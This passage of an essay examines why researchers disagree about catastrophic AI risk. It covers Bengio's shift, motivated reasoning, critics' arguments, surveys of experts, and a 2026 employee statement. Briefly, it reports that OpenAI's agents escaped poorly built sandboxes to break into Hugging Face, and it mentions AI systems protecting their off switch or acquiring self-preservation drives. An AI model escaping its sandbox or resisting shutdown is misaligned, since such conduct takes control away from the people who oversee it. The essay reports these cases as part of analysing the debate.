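Bengio would average that final figure over many experts, which can give a different result from averaging their answers to each question first. If one expert puts both the chance of building the machine and the chance that defenses fail at 90 percent, and another puts both at 10 percent, multiplying each expert's answers gives 81 and 1 percent, which average 41 percent. Averaging the answers first gives 50 percent for each question, and multiplying those gives 25 percent.

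### Fermi and Szilard

People who agree on the probability of a danger may still disagree about what caution requires. Bengio credits Allan Dafoe, who had answered Etzioni with Russell in 2016, with the point that caution in science differs from caution in making decisions. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10 percent. He thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility, which protected science from a claim that might be false. Leo Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions, which protected people from a possible bomb.

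Szilard turned out to be right, but his precautions had awkward results. He feared that Germany would build a bomb first, so he drafted the letter that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in August 1939, which helped start the American bomb project. Germany never came close to building a bomb. AI companies now give a similar reason for building a technology they consider dangerous.

### Evidence and emotion

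Readers cannot tell from Bengio's story how much of his earlier calm was self-protection, because the evidence and his feelings changed in the same few months. In Kunda's caffeine experiment, people with different stakes read the same article. Bengio's stake in his career stayed much the same, but he received startling new evidence and began to imagine his grandson's future.

The evidence alone could have raised Bengio's estimate of the risk substantially, and it should have done the same for a researcher with no grandchildren and no career to protect. In the averaging example, suppose the people who saw no risk had given only a 10 percent chance to a program as good as ChatGPT by 2022, while the middle group had given it 20 percent and the most worried group 40 percent. When the program appears, a Bayesian multiplies each group's weight by the chance it gave to that event, then rescales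 the weights to total 100 percent. The weights change from 60, 30 and 10 percent to 37.5, 37.5 and 25 percent, and the average risk rises from 4.5 to about 9.4 percent.

Hinton's change of mind does not show which of the two causes was responsible either. Bengio told TIME that he and Hinton had reached similar conclusions without talking to each other, but both had seen the same chatbots. Even if Bengio is right about his own motives, his memory of them is weak evidence of what other researchers are thinking. Some of them may have considered Russell's argument calmly and found it unconvincing.

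Bengio's later accounts give more weight to emotion. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, a talk for the safety organization FAR.AI, Bengio (2025) said he had known some of the arguments but had not taken them seriously until he thought about what might happen to his children and grandchild. He said "love, not fear" made him change course. The 2023 post describes a more gradual change, in which better chatbots first led him to revise his AI timelines and his concern then grew through the winter and spring. He wrote it within months of the events, so it is probably the better guide to their order. In 2025 he also cited measurements by METR, an independent evaluator, which suggested that the length of the tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months. At that rate, the length would increase about 380-fold in five years, which he thought would bring AI to human level.

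### From denial to resignation

By 2026 Bengio was applying his explanation to people who agreed with him about the danger. In *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (Goldman, 2026), a January interview in Fortune, he said that many leaders of AI companies shared his concerns. But he said companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic believed they had to stay at the frontier to do any good, and competition encouraged them to see their own work as inherently beneficial. He called this "motivated cognition", and said people do not even let certain thoughts arise if they "threaten who we think we are". This claim goes further than Kunda's findings, in which subjects read the unwelcome article and then judged it harshly. It is also harder to test, because there is no argument to examine if the thought never arises.

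The comforting belief had also changed. Before 2023, Bengio told himself the danger was remote. People who expect dangerous machines within a few years can't tell themselves that, but they can believe that a careful company should build the machines before a careless one does.

On October 8, 2026, the newsletter *Transformer* published an open letter by Bengio, *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*, addressed to researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work. In it he described his past more harshly than he had in 2023. He wrote that he had fallen into motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe", until ChatGPT made the cognitive dissonance too great.

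Most of the people Bengio was addressing already believed the risk was real. A month earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. In *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* (Booth, 2026), Coxon described an atmosphere "of almost resignation" among those who stayed. He said they had accepted the race and tried to make their own work as safe as possible, even if they saw a decent chance of losing control. Bengio quoted the passage in his letter. Russell had listed "nobody can stop it" among the deflections, and it now came from people who feared the outcome as much as he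 did.

Bengio said he was not judging employees who stayed at AI companies, and conceded that they had real reasons to stay, since they have far more information and resources than the public and can use them to improve things. He also acknowledged that their chief executives face pressure from shareholders and rivals. But he did not think the safety teams were slowing the race enough, and he rejected the claims that America must beat China and that each company must beat the others because only it would use the technology morally.

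Access is a good reason to stay only while employees are free to use it. Around the same time, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, who then wrote to its oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued that safety staff "see risks before anyone else", which supports Bengio's concession. But they feared that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explained that he had already chosen to work from outside, at METR, because he thought competition pushed every company to spend too little on safety.

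Scott Alexander made a more ambitious case for staying. As Vitalik Buterin (2026) summarizes it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, careful companies should reach dangerous AI well before their rivals, use the lead to make it safe, and release it at the last possible moment. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that this is much the same as an openly nationalist race, since both plans assume that the good side must accelerate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that quitting in public obviously works. It does attract attention. Coxon's resignation drew out Hubinger's admission and prompted Benton to explain himself sooner than he had planned. Whether quitting reduces the risk depends on who replaces the people who leave and what governments do with the warning, rather than on anyone's motives.

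Zarkesh (2026), another former Anthropic employee, recognized in himself the mechanism Bengio describes. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, he says that people who see themselves as altruists find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful. Anthropic justified its speed partly by citing distrust of its competitors, so the more charitably he viewed them, the less comfortable he felt about his own work. He did not realize how motivated his reasoning had been until he had left. But people who give up a job they were proud of also have a reason to conclude that they were right to leave.

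Zarkesh's experience complicates Bengio's request that employees reflect honestly on whether they want to be part of the race. If Bengio is right about motivated reasoning, they will find that hard while they still have those jobs.

Bengio also has a stake in his own plan for making AI safe, so he has the same kind of reason to believe in it that he once had to believe in deep learning. The plan may well work. LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025, is developing "Scientist AI", which would predict and explain without having goals, and could block dangerous actions by other systems. In January he told Goldman that this research had made him more optimistic "by a big margin", although he admitted that few others who worry about catastrophic risk shared his confidence. In October he announced more than $200 million from Canada and Germany, and told the employees whom he wanted to leave their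 companies that LawZero and similar groups needed people like them.

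## 2023 to 2026: the critics' answers and the evidence on motives

### The Munk Debate

Bengio defended his new position at the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, two months before he published the blog post. He and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat, while LeCun and Mitchell argued that it does not. They mostly answered the arguments rather than discussing their opponents' motives.

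Mitchell thought AI would stay below human level for a long time, and pointed out that researchers in the 1960s had also believed they were close. Bengio's best reply was that he had shared her view until ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed his mind. The record of failed predictions is a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure of a date, whether early or late. AI now makes breakthroughs in mathematics, which makes Mitchell's forecast look poor in hindsight.

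Unlike Mitchell, LeCun thought superhuman AI was possible, though important pieces were missing. He thought it was about as likely to wipe out humanity as an asteroid strike. As in 2019, he trusted engineers not to build a machine they could not control. If criminals misused AI, he expected the good guys to have better AI. But better AI may not be enough if attacking is easier than defending. Someone who releases an engineered virus has to succeed only once, while the defenders have to make a vaccine and get it to billions of people.

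Tegmark asked for humility because nobody could rule out a catastrophe. His argument also needs some estimate of how likely the catastrophe is, since nobody can rule out LeCun's asteroid either.

Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience agreed that AI was an existential threat. Munk Debates (2023) reported that only 3 percent changed their opinions, although by another count, final support was 61 percent. The voting system had broken down, so the organizers collected the final votes by email, probably from fewer people. Even a reliable count would have been hard to interpret, because the larger side had more people to lose. If one person in ten on each side had switched, support would have fallen from 67 to about 64 percent.

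### Present harms

Mitchell had also complained that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI already causes. In December 2025 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made the same complaint at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, in a keynote called "Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?" An audience member objected that researchers already knew about problems such as chatbot addiction. Tufekci answered that she kept hearing people discuss "mass unemployment versus human extinction" instead.

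Alex Reisner, who covered the conference for *The Atlantic*, criticized Bengio in particular. According to Landymore's *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They're Creating*, Bengio warned that powerful people might one day use AI to sway public opinion, but did not mention the fake videos already doing so. He also said little about chatbots' effects on mental health.

Tufekci and Reisner were talking about priorities, so they could be right that public debate neglects present harms even if Bengio is right about the danger.

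Talk of extinction does not seem to have displaced present harms from AI researchers' minds. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the University College London survey of 4,260 people who had recently written AI papers, in which about 3 percent named existential risk as their greatest worry. Malicious use came first with 10.6 percent, followed by misuse with 9.9 percent and misinformation with 8.8 percent. The team collected the answers in the summer of 2024, and only 7.6 percent of those invited took part. Reisner himself thought that many developers worried about tangible problems, while the famous ones talked about imagined ones.

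Experts can also worry about both familiar harms and unprecedented ones. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks of both kinds. They gave 18 of them more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. With practical precautions, five stayed above 10 percent, including weapons and cyberattacks, but also inequality and unemployment. However, the researchers counted a loss of $100 billion as catastrophic, and a single hurricane can cost that much.

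### The critics of autumn 2026

Two events in 2026 greatly intensified the dispute. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and in September, Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, responded to Coxon within days in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He accepted that superintelligence would presumably arrive one day. But he said that even if it wanted to take over, someone still had to explain how it would kill every person, and he had never seen anyone do this well. He thought the best attempt was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, but he found its explanation weak.

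This is a serious objection to confident predictions of extinction by 2030. People live on remote islands and in submarines, and a plan that kills 99 percent of humanity leaves about 80 million survivors. But the machine could cause an existential catastrophe without killing everyone. A novice can also be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing which moves the champion will make. Marcus could fairly answer that chess has fixed rules and equal armies, whereas in a war against machines, people would start with nearly all the weapons and factories.

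Marcus also discussed motives, but more carefully than most. He defended Coxon against what he called character assassination, and he believed that people at the companies were sincerely afraid. He complained that those who warn of doom are "fabulous" at getting publicity and funding, perhaps close to a billion dollars by now, and that every warning makes investors give the companies billions more. If he was right, the warnings have done harm, but they could still be true. He gave no evidence that investors were responding to the warnings rather than to what the products could do.

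LeCun was harsher when Forlini (2026) asked him about the Hugging Face break-in for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He said the agents had done exactly what people asked them to do. They were supposed to be in sandboxes (sealed-off environments for testing software), but he called the sandboxes "leaky and horribly designed" and said such incidents were totally preventable.

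He may well be right about the sandboxes, but this makes his older argument harder to defend, because knowing that an accident can be prevented is reassuring only if people can be relied on to prevent it. In 2019 he said people would have to be unbelievably stupid to build a powerful machine without safeguards. By his own account, one of the world's leading AI companies has now tested its agents behind very poor safeguards.

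LeCun spent the rest of his answer on the people who worry. He said that many in AI safety have "an agenda to push," meaning effective altruism, a philosophical movement long concerned with AI risk. He accused its followers in the laboratories of "paranoia" and called Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, "completely deluded." Some staff at AI companies have indeed sought counseling because they feared their work could do serious harm, but they could feel that distress whether the danger is real or imaginary.

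Three days later *Libération* published an interview with Michael I. Jordan, an influential machine learning researcher and emeritus professor at Berkeley, where Russell also works. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, Cerf (2026) asked why Hinton and Bengio were raising the alarm. Jordan partly exempted Bengio from his criticism because Bengio at least works on safety. He thought Hinton's argument about AI copies that pool what they learn depended on two earlier steps: that scientists understand how the brain works and that they can reproduce it in silicon. "None of the steps in this argument is credible," he said.

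Jordan did not say what was wrong with each step. The first step is the weakest, since neuroscientists are far from understanding the brain, but the argument does not need it. Engineers already build capable machines that work quite differently from brains. They also routinely train models on thousands of chips at once and combine the results. It is still uncertain whether pooling knowledge in this way would produce the explosive growth that Hinton expects.

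Jordan attributed the younger worriers' concern to naivety, status and virtue. He said many of the young people at AI companies are not really engineers, know that resigning will attract attention, and can feel virtuous about it while keeping their stock options. That description fits Coxon poorly because, as Marcus pointed out, Coxon had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. The stock options also count against Jordan's explanation. A warning that slows a company down will probably make its shares worth less, so an employee who still owns some has a financial reason to keep quiet.

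### Motives on both sides

Almost everyone in this dispute has a possible motive for their position. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, put the chance of an AI doomsday at 0 percent and said that the AI leaders who warn of one must have ulterior reasons, according to Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. Huang sells the chips those leaders use to train their models. LeCun has his own AI company, AMI Labs. On the other side, safety researchers depend on donors who fear a catastrophe, and Coxon became famous by warning of one. Since money, careers and attention could explain the views on both sides, motives don't help an outsider decide who is right.

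The critics disagree about whether the warnings help the companies. In May 2026, Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026) quoted LeCun as saying that chief executives have a "vested interest" in making their products seem powerful. He was talking about Amodei's predictions of job losses. By October he was calling talk of extinction the worst marketing campaign imaginable. Marcus thinks the talk attracts investors, and Jordan thinks it will give the companies an excuse when they miss their financial targets. The charge of selfish motives doesn't explain much if critics can make it whether the warnings raise a company's value or lower it.

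Yampolskiy, who considers a catastrophe almost certain, rejects the idea that the two sides are equally compromised. He thinks AI developers have a conflict of interest because their income, funding and reputation depend on the work continuing. By Marcus's estimate, safety advocates have raised about a billion dollars in total, while AI companies raise billions at a time. Institutions usually act on a conflict of interest without waiting for proof of bias. For example, a judge who owns shares in a company should not hear its case, even if the judge is honest.

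Yampolskiy's argument is a good reason for someone other than the developers to decide whether a machine is safe enough to release, but it does not show that the machine is dangerous. The argument also applies to anyone whose standing depends on AI being dangerous, including Yampolskiy. O'Donovan and colleagues recommend skepticism toward everyone with a financial or political stake, which would leave few experts to listen to.

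### Other reasons for dismissing the risk

Researchers may dismiss catastrophic risk for at least three reasons other than self-interest. They may not know the arguments, they may be worse off for raising them, or they may expect AI to develop differently.

Severin Field tested the first possibility in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts, about 10 percent of those invited. He asked how well they knew several ideas from AI safety, including "instrumental convergence," the claim that machines with very different objectives would pursue the same intermediate goals, as Russell's coffee robot does when it protects its off switch. Sixty-three percent had at most heard of the term, and 21 percent knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of it.) A third were unfamiliar even with the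 "alignment problem," a much more common phrase.

The experts who knew these terms worried more. Among those who knew "scalable oversight," which means methods for supervising machines more capable than people, 15 percent thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the others. Field suggests that the skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement.

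His data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing "instrumental convergence" and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that opinion (0.23 squared). People may also have learned the vocabulary because they were already worried. And experts can understand an argument without knowing its name, since 51 percent agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

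Field also ran a better test, in which he randomly assigned each respondent one of four texts to read, including a piece by Russell and, for comparison, a *WIRED* article that did not mention existential risk. Their opinions barely changed. If ignorance of the arguments were the main cause of skepticism, Russell's text should have had some effect. But this is weak evidence, because the text was a short excerpt and only about 20 people read it.

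Social pressure is harder to measure. Coxon said that executives and senior researchers try to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. If many researchers hold back publicly, surveys should reveal more concern than their public statements do. Surveys have found considerable concern. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, depending on the wording. Even among those who expected AI to do more good than harm, nearly half gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, questioned another 1,580 researchers in 2024 and summarized their view of advanced AI in the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

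These surveys may exaggerate researchers' concern. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, told Scientific American in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he had declined to take part because the questions were written from a doomer's perspective. If other skeptics also declined, the real figures would be lower. Social pressure can explain why a worried researcher stays silent, but not why LeCun, who speaks freely, says he isn't worried.

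Differences in forecasts explain more of the open disagreement. Mitchell expected a long wait, and 42 percent of the experts Field surveyed agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was too far away to worry about. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. The London survey did not define AGI, and 51 percent of its respondents thought it was inevitable. About 5 percent of that group named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1 percent of those who did not think AGI inevitable. Hype worried 2 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second.

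Forecasts alone cannot explain researchers' resistance, because Marcus expects superintelligence eventually and LeCun thought it possible. They are not entirely separate from self-interest either. Bengio now thinks he held on to his earlier forecast partly because it was comfortable.

### Company employees and academics

If self-interest were a major cause of dismissal, people who work for AI companies might be expected to dismiss the risk more than academics do. Field's survey allows a rough comparison. These are the average answers to four of his statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

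| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

People in industry were slightly more likely than academics to call the risks overstated, as would be expected if self-interest shaped their views. But they were less likely to think that AGI was too distant to matter, that an off switch would always work, or that safety research was a waste of time. The industry figures probably come from only about 14 people, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

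The London survey is much larger, with 23 percent of respondents in companies or government, and its results are also mixed. Company researchers were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI. Almost none of them named environmental damage as their greatest worry, compared with 2 percent of those in universities, and self-interest might explain the difference. Yet they were more likely to name hype (7 percent to 4) and job losses (9 percent to 7), though neither worry reflects well on their employers.

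None of these comparisons isolates motive. People who fear AI may refuse to work for the companies, or may join them to work on safety. Company researchers also see the newest models first, so they have different evidence as well as different incentives. Neither survey included a test like Kunda's caffeine study.

### The employees' statement

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that there was "a real risk" of AI developing too fast for people to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that work.

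The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and several of Anthropic's founders. This makes it hard to argue that insiders in general deny the risk, or that a large financial stake prevents people from seeing it. Jordan's description of the worried as naive young non-engineers also does not fit the chief scientists. Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in "a deadly race" and had to coordinate to survive.

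The number of signatures does not measure how common this view is, because thousands of other employees did not sign and nobody recorded why. Signing also took little courage at a company whose leaders had signed.

Jordan dismisses the companies' calls for regulation as theater, meant to make them look like the good guys while they carry on. The statement gives him some support, because its signatories asked for the ability to slow down later but did not promise to slow down themselves. They explained that competition puts every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. That may be true, but Bengio suspected in his October letter that this same belief keeps people comfortable in their jobs. An employee can be honest about the danger and still judge his own part in it too generously. Support for a binding limit that would cost the signatories' own companies money would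 be better evidence against Jordan's view, but signing the statement did not require that.
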